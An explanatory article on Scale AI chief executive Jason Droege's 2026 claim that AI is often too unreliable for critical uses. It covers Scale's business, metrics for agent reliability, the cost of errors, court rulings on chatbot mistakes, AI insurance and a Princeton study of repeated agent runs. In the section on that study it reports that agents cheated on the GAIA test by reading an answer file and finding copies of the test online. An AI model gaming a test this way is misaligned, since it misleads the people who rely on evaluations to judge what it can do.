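# Scale AI's claim that AI is not reliable enough for critical uses

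## What Droege said and what Scale AI sells

Scale AI is an American company that supplies training data and tests to AI model developers, and builds AI applications for companies and governments. On 6 May 2026 Axios published an interview with Jason Droege, then Scale's chief executive. Axios reported his view that AI is often too unreliable for mission-critical use by business, government and the military, because mistakes in such settings can have serious consequences.

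A model is a trained AI system, such as Claude or GPT, that produces text, code or decisions from an input. An agent is a model with tools that let it take actions over many steps, such as editing files or issuing refunds. A use is mission-critical if a mistake can cause large, lasting or irreversible harm to the organisation or to people. *Ten Years of Scale* (Droege, 2026), an essay for the company's anniversary, gives the examples of hospitals, where a wrong diagnosis can kill patients, and financial institutions, where a bad decision can cost billions.

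### The interview and the memo

"Often too unreliable" is Axios's paraphrase of Droege. The sentence Axios quotes directly, "The cost of mistakes in these environments can be high," is about how much harm an error does, not how frequently errors happen. The word "often" also leaves room for critical uses in which AI is already reliable enough, so neither one bank running an AI system safely nor one disaster would settle whether Droege is right.

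The interview was prompted by a memo to Scale's staff of more than 1,300, titled "The Reliability Race", which Axios was the first to report. Droege said he wrote it to focus employees on what customers tell him matters most, which is making AI reliable enough to earn a return on the large sums they have spent on it. "Reliability at this level depends on human intelligence," he wrote. He added that Scale's forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation, ensure reliability for that customer's own tasks.

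Droege also said customers had told him that even when an AI product usually worked beautifully, it could make huge mistakes, and that this became a reason not to adopt it. This is probably the most informative part of the interview, because the complaint is about unpredictable failures rather than average quality. A customer who usually gets good results but can't predict the bad ones has a reason to hold back that a better average alone would not remove. The evidence is still second-hand, the customers are unnamed, and Droege is a supplier who hopes to solve the problem they describe.

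He had said similar things before, with varying force. In September 2025 he told an Axios conference that many business leaders think they can "drop a model in", get fast results and start cutting jobs, an idea he called "preposterous" at that point, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. In April 2026, three weeks before the interview about the memo, he told a conference in Washington that AI was still too unreliable for *some* of the most important decisions, according to Semafor's *Scale’s CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026). His example was a financial error that costs a company an extra $200,000 a year in tax. He added that the technology is not mature enough to solve many problems reliably and safely, and that Scale steers its customers away from those problems.

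Droege set a much harsher standard in the anniversary essay, which came out on 14 May and ends with the same slogan about a reliability race. He wrote that fields such as medicine, law and defence need applications that work "reliably, every single time", and that in national security the margin for error is zero. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every AI system and every human employee, so the claim that AI often fails to meet it would be true but not very interesting. Droege himself had conceded to Semafor that "humans make mistakes all the time". A more useful reading, which also fits the quotation in Axios, is that the reliability a task requires depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that AI often falls short on tasks where mistakes would be serious.

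### From labelling data to building applications

Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale in 2016, after starting work on it as a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scale's early business was supplying labelled images to developers of self-driving cars and other vision systems. People marked what each part of an image showed, and models learned from the marked images. When language models came along, Scale began to sell human annotations and feedback on text, with OpenAI as an early partner, Emily Xue, Scale's head of enterprise AI, told Software Engineering Daily (2026). By Droege's count, 15 billion human decisions have gone into models through Scale, and the company has paid the people who made them more than $1 billion. These workers range from clickworkers to lawyers, engineers and people with doctorates, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s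 Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

Scale also evaluates models by setting them tasks and measuring how well they do. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One of its tests is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many academic subjects, which Scale produced with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

Scale AI's newer business builds applications and agents on top of other companies' models. One unit serves private companies and another serves the US and other governments. *Agentic Solutions for Enterprise*, a company sales page, offers to place experts in the customer's offices to pick suitable uses for AI and then build and run the systems.

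Much of this work has little to do with how capable the model is. Xue gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, where patients arrive from other health systems with hundreds of printed pages of medical history. An agent cannot use those pages until somebody has built a way to take them in. A more recent case is the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026), published on 3 December, announces a tool for drafting and tracking side letters, the separate agreements that investors negotiate when an investment firm raises a new fund. A single fundraising can involve several hundred side letters, and junior lawyers currently search for earlier terms by hand.

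Xue also said that a model that does well on tests can disappoint inside a company because the engineers who train models see very little of what businesses need. They have made the fastest progress in mathematics and code, where a correct answer is comparatively easy to define. In healthcare, by contrast, an academic medical centre and a community clinic may want different things from AI and disagree about what counts as acceptable. Xue worked on Google's Gemini models before joining Scale and so has seen both sides, but the explanation also describes the gap that Xue's unit is paid to fill.

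### Meta's stake

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The stake carries no votes, and the price valued Scale at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang left for Meta, where he became chief AI officer, and Droege, until then Scale's chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive. Wang is still Scale's chair, as Estrada (2026) noted in December in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*.

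The deal put the data business in an awkward position because developers that compete with Meta had been giving Scale a view of how they train their models, and Meta now owned almost half of the company. Within days, Fortune published *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Google and Elon Musk's xAI also paused their work with Scale, according to media reports cited by CNBC (2025). In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege insisted that Meta, a customer since 2019, had "no preferential access". In July 2025 he laid off 200 employees, about 14% of the workforce.

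Scale's interest in reliability seems to predate the loss of its data customers. In an open letter in June 2025, Droege wrote that Scale had been building up its applications units for several years, "long before this deal". Forbes reported that his first priority was to shift investment from labelling to applications for clients such as Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco. The company told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. In September 2025, Droege had put the applications business at $200 million to $300 million, which would be between a fifth and a third of the total if the two figures are comparable.

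### Scale sells the remedy

An obvious objection is that Droege was describing a problem his own company sells the remedy for. He did little to hide this. After recounting customers' fear of huge mistakes, he told Axios that Scale had seen "an opportunity" in the gap between expectations and reality. Axios also noted that he wanted to show the company was more than a data annotation business.

The message also predates the customer conversations of spring 2026. CNBC reported that Droege gave Scale a new mission at a staff meeting in September 2025, "to develop reliable AI systems for the world's most important decisions". The mission under Wang had been to "strengthen human sovereignty". Scale AI's home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, uses nearly the same line as a slogan, and its recruiting page features the Axios interview under the heading "In The News", so the interview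 was at least partly publicity.

Scale's commercial interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to check the claim against evidence from people who do not share that interest. Researchers outside Scale provide such evidence by measuring how reliably AI systems work. A supplier that calls AI unreliable also risks frightening off buyers. Turning down unsuitable projects means giving up some income, but it also avoids some embarrassing failures, so this should not count for much. Companies that sell models have a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

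The objection has more force against the second half of Droege's message, that Scale's engineers *ensure* reliability. This is a strong claim about Scale's product, whereas the first half, that AI is often too unreliable for critical work, is about AI in general. The two halves have to go together because the company does not think AI should stay out of critical work. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) said its platform "powers mission-critical AI programs" for governments and large companies. Its position seems to be that a model by itself is often not good enough, but a model with Scale's data, testing and people around it can be. Someone could accept the first part of that position without being convinced of the second.

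The interview contains no failure rates for either part. Droege did not say which models or tasks he had in mind, or how low the rate would have to be before a hospital or an army should rely on them. A short news interview is not the place for a table of results, but the omission matters more because Scale tests models as a business and is presumably in a good position to supply such numbers. Its incoming finance chief, Paul Vogel, said in Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026) that the hard problem in enterprise AI "is no longer capability. It is proof." Droege's claim needs the same kind of proof, which readers will have to find elsewhere.

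### A new chief executive

Droege had been interim chief executive from the start, although Forbes reported in May 2026 that people inside the company saw him as its long-term leader. On 30 July 2026 Scale announced that its board had appointed Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive from 10 August. Droege was to help with the handover for some months.

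DeSouza has also talked about reliability, but in milder terms. He said in Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* that organisations understand the potential of AI, "but they want help realizing that potential and deploying AI responsibly ...". This is a claim about demand for help, and it is much weaker than Droege's view of how AI performs today. DeSouza also presented applications as an addition to the data business, where he expects demand to keep growing.

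The company nevertheless expects applications to become its main source of revenue, as Dennis Cinelli, then its finance chief, told CNBC in November 2025. When deSouza's appointment became public, Axios cited a company blog post saying that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months, which would be around the start of 2028. If that forecast holds, Scale will soon earn most of its money from customers who pay it to make AI dependable.

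## What reliability means and how it differs from a high success rate

Droege told Axios about customers whose AI products usually worked beautifully but could make huge mistakes. A success rate, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly, does not measure how serious its mistakes are. Two systems can fail equally often but on very different tasks, and cause very different amounts of harm.

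Suppose two systems each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One fails on every handwritten invoice, which make up a tenth of the total, and never on anything else. The other fails on one invoice in ten at random. With the first system, the company can send only the handwritten invoices to a clerk, but with the second, a clerk has to check every invoice to find the errors, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast and argues that reliability needs its own measurements alongside accuracy.

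Predictable failure is an advantage only if somebody knows the pattern. If the company has not noticed that handwriting is the problem, the same few suppliers will get the wrong payment every month, which may well be worse than scattered errors.

### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing treat reliability. They found that four concerns recur, though their names vary: consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

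A consistent system gives the same result each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund request three times and refuses the same request twice. One customer gets a refund and another in identical circumstances does not, which is unfair and possibly a legal problem for the airline.

Robustness means a system keeps working when the wording, the data format or the tools change slightly. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and a robust agent treats them alike. The Princeton measure divides the success rate after such a change by the success rate before it, and caps the score at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

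Predictability is whether users can tell in advance when a system is likely to fail. Part of it is calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a tool that looks for bugs in code reports 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time, a team that trusts the number will hold up a lot of good code. The calibration score groups tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. But a well-calibrated system can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, whether a system is more confident about the tasks it gets right than those it gets wrong.

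The severity of failures separates two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes deletes shared documents for good. Rabanser and colleagues score this dimension, which they call safety in a narrow sense, as

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it happens).

They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

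More of each quality is not always better. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every day is very consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that accuracy and reliability are no longer distinct for a system that is always right, but they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder tests as models improve.

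### Putting a number on consistency

For a single task, let p be the success rate over repeated runs. The outcome consistency of that task is

(2p − 1)².

A task with a success rate of one half (p = 0.5) scores 0, because knowing the rate doesn't help predict the next result. A success rate of 0.9 scores 0.64, and a rate of 1 scores 1. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². If approval was the right answer, the refund agent has p = 0.6 and scores only 0.04.

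A task that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is only informative next to a success rate. It also overstates the consistency of erratic systems when the number of runs is small. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a system with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Two other measures are based on several attempts. The older, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* because customers need an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. They consider pass@k suitable for work such as programming, where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt.

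Testers can estimate both from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The estimate for a whole test is the average over all tasks.

The two invoice systems look like this:

| | Always fails on the same tenth of tasks | Fails at random on a tenth of attempts |
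|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |

Random failure is the better kind to have when retrying is easy and there is a way to recognise a correct result, but it is worse when every attempt takes effect immediately.

### GPT-4o's result on τ-bench

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built at the AI company Sierra, simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to read and change a database, under a written policy about what it may do. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the customer received the necessary information.

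GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best available in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the 115 retail tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, the model would succeed eight times in a row on about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). Yao and colleagues measured about 25%.

The gap shows that failures cluster on certain tasks. For instance, the model might always succeed on a quarter of the tasks and succeed 48% of the time on the rest. That would give a success rate of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%, because nearly all the cases of eight successes in a row would come from the easy tasks. The real spread was probably more gradual. When Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, success rates differed widely from task to task.

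But GPT-4o's failures were only partly clustered on particular tasks. If it had always failed the same tasks and always passed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%, the same as its success rate. The measured pass^8 was far lower, at 25%, so on many tasks the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A customer would struggle to anticipate these failures.

Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the simulated customer phrased things differently from run to run. The result therefore reflects both the agent's consistency and its robustness to different wording. Faulty tasks have the opposite effect and reduce variation. A task with a wrong answer key fails every time whatever the agent does, which looks like clustering. Of 40 failures the team inspected, four came from faulty instructions to the simulated customer, which is probably too few to change the overall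 result.

### How errors compound

Agents often work through many steps, and a small error rate per step adds up quickly. If every step has to succeed, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the chance of completing n steps is qⁿ, where q is the success rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time. To complete them 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

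Real agents break these assumptions in at least two ways. One is that errors tend to come in runs, because, as *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out, a confused agent tends to stay confused. The effect on the 37% depends on what the 1% error rate measures. If it is the chance of an error at each step when none has occurred yet, 37% of chains are still free of errors, but the others contain more of them. If it is an average over all steps, including those the agent takes while confused, more than 37% of chains will contain no error, for the same reason that GPT-4o beat 2% on τ-bench.

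The other departure, correction, probably matters more. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they affect later steps, a 1% error rate at each step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But correction only helps with mistakes that the agent can notice and undo. An agent may never notice a wrong figure that looks plausible, and it may be unable to take back a payment to the wrong account.

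Experiments also suggest that the simple formula poorly predicts how agents will perform on a particular job. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-source models tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and awarded partial credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One explanation is that a job that takes a person hours does not always take an agent many steps. Rabanser and colleagues say that how errors build up and how well agents recover from them are open research questions.

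### Nines and the aviation standard

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Two nines means 99% success, three nines means 99.9% and five nines means 99.999%. Each extra nine cuts failures by 90%, so a million tasks would produce 10,000 failures at two nines, 1,000 at three and 10 at five.

In *New Paper*, an article about the Princeton research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that AI working on its own in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that this is uncertain. They do not think progress is linear, though a linear projection of the trend they measured would have brought agents to perfect reliability within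 three years.

High reliability also takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. A system would have to pass about 3,000 representative tasks without failing before a tester could be 95% confident that it had reached three nines (99.9% reliability). For five nines (99.999%), it would have to pass about 300,000. A test with 115 tasks, even with eight attempts at each, is too small to demonstrate either level.

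Aviation is the usual example of very high reliability. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners in the United States, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers. A minor failure, which slightly increases the crew's workload, is acceptable about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for major failures and once in 10 million for hazardous ones. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, it is about once in a billion.

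The last figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, and so set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a higher accident rate, four per million hours in the 1970s, but reaches the same targets because regulators wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones.

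No individual part of an aircraft has to be this reliable. The FAA expects manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail and to use backups, separation between systems and warnings to the crew to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Holding an AI model on its own to a one-in-a-billion standard therefore compares a component with a complete system designed to survive component failures.

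Aviation counts failures per hour of exposure, while tests of AI count failures per task. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many tasks the system does in an hour. An agent with five nines will fail about once every 100 hours if it handles 1,000 requests an hour, but only about once every 100,000 hours, or roughly 11 years, if it handles one request an hour. The FAA makes a similar conversion when it divides the probability of a failure per flight by the length of an average flight.

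Even after that conversion, the two rates would measure different things. The one-in-a-billion limit covers only catastrophic failures, while an ordinary AI test counts a misspelt name and an emptied bank account as one failure each. A fair comparison would need a separate failure rate for each level of severity.

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Applying this definition to AI agents would require agreement on what counts as normal operation. Aircraft manufacturers can state those conditions because they know a good deal about how long flights last and what weather planes fly through. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent working on the open web encounters pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. There is therefore no typical hour of work over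 which to count its failures.

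## What a mistake costs

People happily use AI to draft emails even if one draft in a hundred contains a mistake, because the sender reads the draft first and can fix it in a minute. Few companies would let the same AI send payments if one in a hundred went to the wrong account, because a lost payment does far more harm than a clumsy sentence.

### The break-even error rate

Let b be the benefit of giving a task to AI, e the error rate and L the average loss per error. If nobody reviews the work, the net value per task is

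b − eL.

The average gain per task is positive as long as the error rate is below b/L, the break-even error rate, where b is the saving on each task and L is the harm from each mistake. Suppose AI saves $2 of staff time on each email or payment, a bad email does $20 of harm, and a misdirected payment does $1,000. The break-even error rate is then 10% for emails and 0.2% for payments. If the AI gets 1% of each wrong, the company gains an average of $1.80 per email and loses an average of $8 per payment.

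If a review costs c per task and catches a share d of the errors before they do harm, the net value becomes

b − c − e(1 − d)L.

Droege's example of a costly mistake was an error that makes a company pay an extra $200,000 a year in tax. He gave no other figures, so the rest of the numbers here are invented. Suppose AI saves $500 on each tax return and makes the $200,000 mistake on 0.5% of them. The expected loss is $1,000 per return, twice the benefit. A reviewer who charges $100 can change the result completely:

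| | No review | Review catches 90% | Review catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss from missed mistakes | $1,000 | $100 | $400 |
| Net value per return | −$500 | $300 | $0 |
| Break-even error rate | 0.25% | 2% | 0.5% |

Without review, the AI would have to be right 99.75% of the time to break even, which is between two and three nines. With a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes, 98% is enough. According to Semafor, Droege said a human adviser could easily spot such an error, which assumes a high catch rate. A company would need to measure that rate, because at 60% the whole gain disappears.

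Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

The error rate is harder to measure than the formula suggests. *One note in three* (2026) examines three AI scribes, products that write up a doctor's consultation as a medical note. Loosening the review standard alone raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. Under the stricter standard, reviewers rejected about nine in ten suspected errors. The extra errors counted under the lenient standard are probably more doubtful or trivial, so the average loss per error is lower. Multiplying the 97% by the loss from a serious medical error would therefore give an alarming but meaningless number.

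### Pricing errors in tax returns

The same arithmetic works on real test results. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested AI models on 100 invented US tax cases and put a price on every wrong answer. Overstating the tax cost the full overpayment. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% cost a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Other understatements cost nothing. A refusal to answer cost $270, the amount the average American spends on filing a return.

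The average of these costs is the lowest price a company could charge for the service if it paid for errors in its clients' returns. When the models calculated the tax directly, OpenAI's o3 made 44 errors and its GPT-4.1 made 52. But o3's errors cost about $6,400 per return and GPT-4.1's only about $530, so o3 was 12 times as expensive to rely on despite its better success rate. Meta's Llama 3.3 was a more extreme case, making 91 errors when it calculated directly, at a cost of about $1,100 per return. When told to write a program to do the calculation, it declined 56 cases and made only 43 errors, but the cost rose to about $252,000 per return. The margin of uncertainty on that figure is larger than the figure itself, so a few enormous errors probably account for most of the cost.

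A fairly high error rate can also be affordable. In the cheapest setup, GPT-5 translated the facts of each case into a program that already contained the tax rules, and ordinary software did the calculation. It gave nine wrong answers, an error rate of 9%, and declined five cases. Most of the errors cost little, and the average cost was $15.78.

This test favours AI, because Jurayj and colleagues used simplified tax law with the ambiguities removed, and people had to translate the rules into code beforehand. *TaxLab*, from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, is a harder test with newer models, in which agents fill in complete federal returns and have to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. On 55 synthetic cases, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored highest for the final outcome of the return, at 81.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key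 field correct, at 64.0%. DAPLab did not estimate what the errors would cost, so these figures can't go straight into the formula, but mistakes would have to cost very little for an AI working alone at this level to be worth using.

Stronger models' errors were concentrated in a few tax issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. An accountant who knew this could check that part of the return more carefully and catch more errors in the same amount of time.

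### What the averages leave out

A gamble can be good on average and still ruin the person who takes it. Suppose a small tax practice uses the 90% reviewer, keeps the whole benefit and promises to pay for its clients' losses. It earns $400 on a normal return, but one return in 2,000 contains a mistake that costs it $200,000. If it starts with no reserves, it has about a 22% chance of making such a mistake before it has earned enough to cover the loss. A large accounting firm could cover the loss and come out ahead over thousands of returns.

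Large firms face a different problem because many of their mistakes can have the same cause. If an AI has an independent 0.5% chance of making a mistake on each of 10,000 returns, it will make about 50 mistakes, and rarely fewer than 30 or more than 70. At $200,000 each, the expected loss is $10 million. If there is instead a 0.5% chance that a single fault spoils all 10,000 returns, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the firm will very probably lose nothing and has a small chance of losing $2 billion. Human advisers also repeat their misunderstandings, but usually only for their own clients, whereas thousands of companies may rely on one model.

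A mistake costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. Droege's figure was $200,000 *a year*, so a company that only notices after three years and cannot get the money back loses $600,000. That lowers the break-even error rate without review from 0.25% to about 0.08%. An unnoticed fault also keeps affecting new cases.

Some harm, such as a death from a wrong diagnosis, is irreversible. A hospital could still enter a sum for L, such as the damages it expects to pay, and using the AI might then be justified under the formula. But the patient never agreed to that sum and may get little of the benefit. This is a good reason to limit the probability of the worst failures, as aviation regulators do, and to apply the expected-loss rule only to systems within that limit.

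### Humans make mistakes too

Droege grants that humans make mistakes all the time, and an AI that makes mistakes may still be better than the people it would replace. The fair comparison is between the AI and the current human process, including its checks.

In the tax example, suppose the $500 is what AI saves compared with a human preparer. The calculation above then assumes the human makes no errors. If the human process, after all its checks, still lets the $200,000 mistake through on 0.2% of returns, AI without review raises the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The net loss shrinks from $500 to $100 per return, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.25% to 0.45%. Jurayj and colleagues' figures have the same flaw, because they include a $270 cost when the AI hands a case to a person but nothing for the errors that person then makes.

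Not using AI can also cause harm. A patient who waits months for a specialist may be worse off than one who gets a quick but less accurate answer from an AI, and a taxpayer who can't afford an adviser may make more mistakes alone than with AI. But someone who can get competent advice at a reasonable price loses little by waiting for better AI.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports a direct comparison for office work, in which three people and several AI agents answered the same 30 questions from documents. Given the right pages, the people took about four times as long as the average agent, and their accuracy was about 28% lower in relative terms when answers had to be exact. When everyone had to search the full collection, agents given text already extracted from the documents were about nine times as fast as the people and 64% more accurate in relative terms, but agents often struggled to read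 the original PDF files.

This is decent evidence that people are a weak benchmark for tedious document work. It is weaker evidence about critical uses, because the sample was small and a wrong answer harmed nobody. It also compares how often errors occur but not how large they are, and the tax results show that this can be misleading. A person who calculates a tax bill of $20 million for a family with an ordinary income will probably notice that something is wrong. Neither tax study tested human preparers on the same cases, so they don't show whether an accountant would have done better.

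### Who pays for the mistake

A company that uses AI has less reason to prevent mistakes if somebody else bears the loss. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. In fact, the airline did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt asked for a refund of the difference in fare, and Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

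In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Few people would spend over a year pursuing such a sum, so even with this ruling a company may pay for only a fraction of the harm its chatbot does.

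A more recent German case involved people who had not used the AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had falsely connected two related publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the legal protections for companies that only host or find other people's material did not apply. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The order is an interim injunction and awards no damages. Google has said it intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination*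 (2026).

A Chinese court was more lenient. A user sued after an AI app gave the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*. The court held that the AI's promise did not bind the provider, and that providers must take reasonable measures and warn users but need not guarantee accuracy. The Canadian ruling also depended on reasonable care, but Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily have checked.

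A company that accepts liability may still want insurance against the largest losses, but many insurers are moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include cover for professional errors. An accounting firm with that exclusion would probably have to pay for an AI's $200,000 tax mistake itself. Nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt Verisk's clauses, and a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal thought some would prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

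A small market for such cover already exists. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 another insurer, Cowbell, plans to cover small American businesses that use AI agents, including for misdirected transactions. Insurers often base these policies on simulations of how likely the AI is to make errors, so their premiums partly reflect estimates of eL. Because insurers lose money if they estimate too low, these premiums are better evidence of reliability than a supplier's assurances.

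## What repeated tests of AI agents found

Developers usually test an agent by running each task once and reporting a success rate, which doesn't show whether the agent would get the same task right again. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran the same tasks several times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026. Success rates rose a lot over that period, but the researchers concluded that reliability had improved only slightly.

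### How the Princeton study worked

The study used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps to answer, such as finding a web page, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Only an exact answer counts, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second set came from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

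According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Results still varied because of factors such as how busy the provider's servers were. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at the default setting. Half of the models from 2025 and 2026 are reasoning models, which may have made the newer models look somewhat less consistent than they would have at zero.

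For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. In other runs, the researchers changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields, or triggered a fault in 20% of the agent's calls to tools and online services. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules.

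The final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, fixed two problems in the first preprint. First, agents could cheat on GAIA because they had access to a file containing the correct answers, and many found copies of the test online. Second, the formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected results replace the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first reported for this measure. The 15 agents now score between 58% and 84% on GAIA.

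### Consistency depends on the kind of work

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives separate scores for each set of tasks. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026:

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.88 | 0.89 |
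| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 99% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Princeton HAL ranks GPT-5.5 second of the 15 agents for reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA it ranks only eighth, mainly because of its poor consistency, and ties with an agent that gets 34% of the questions right. A GAIA agent can search the web in many ways, and a different first search may lead to a different answer, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has a small set of tools and a written policy to follow.

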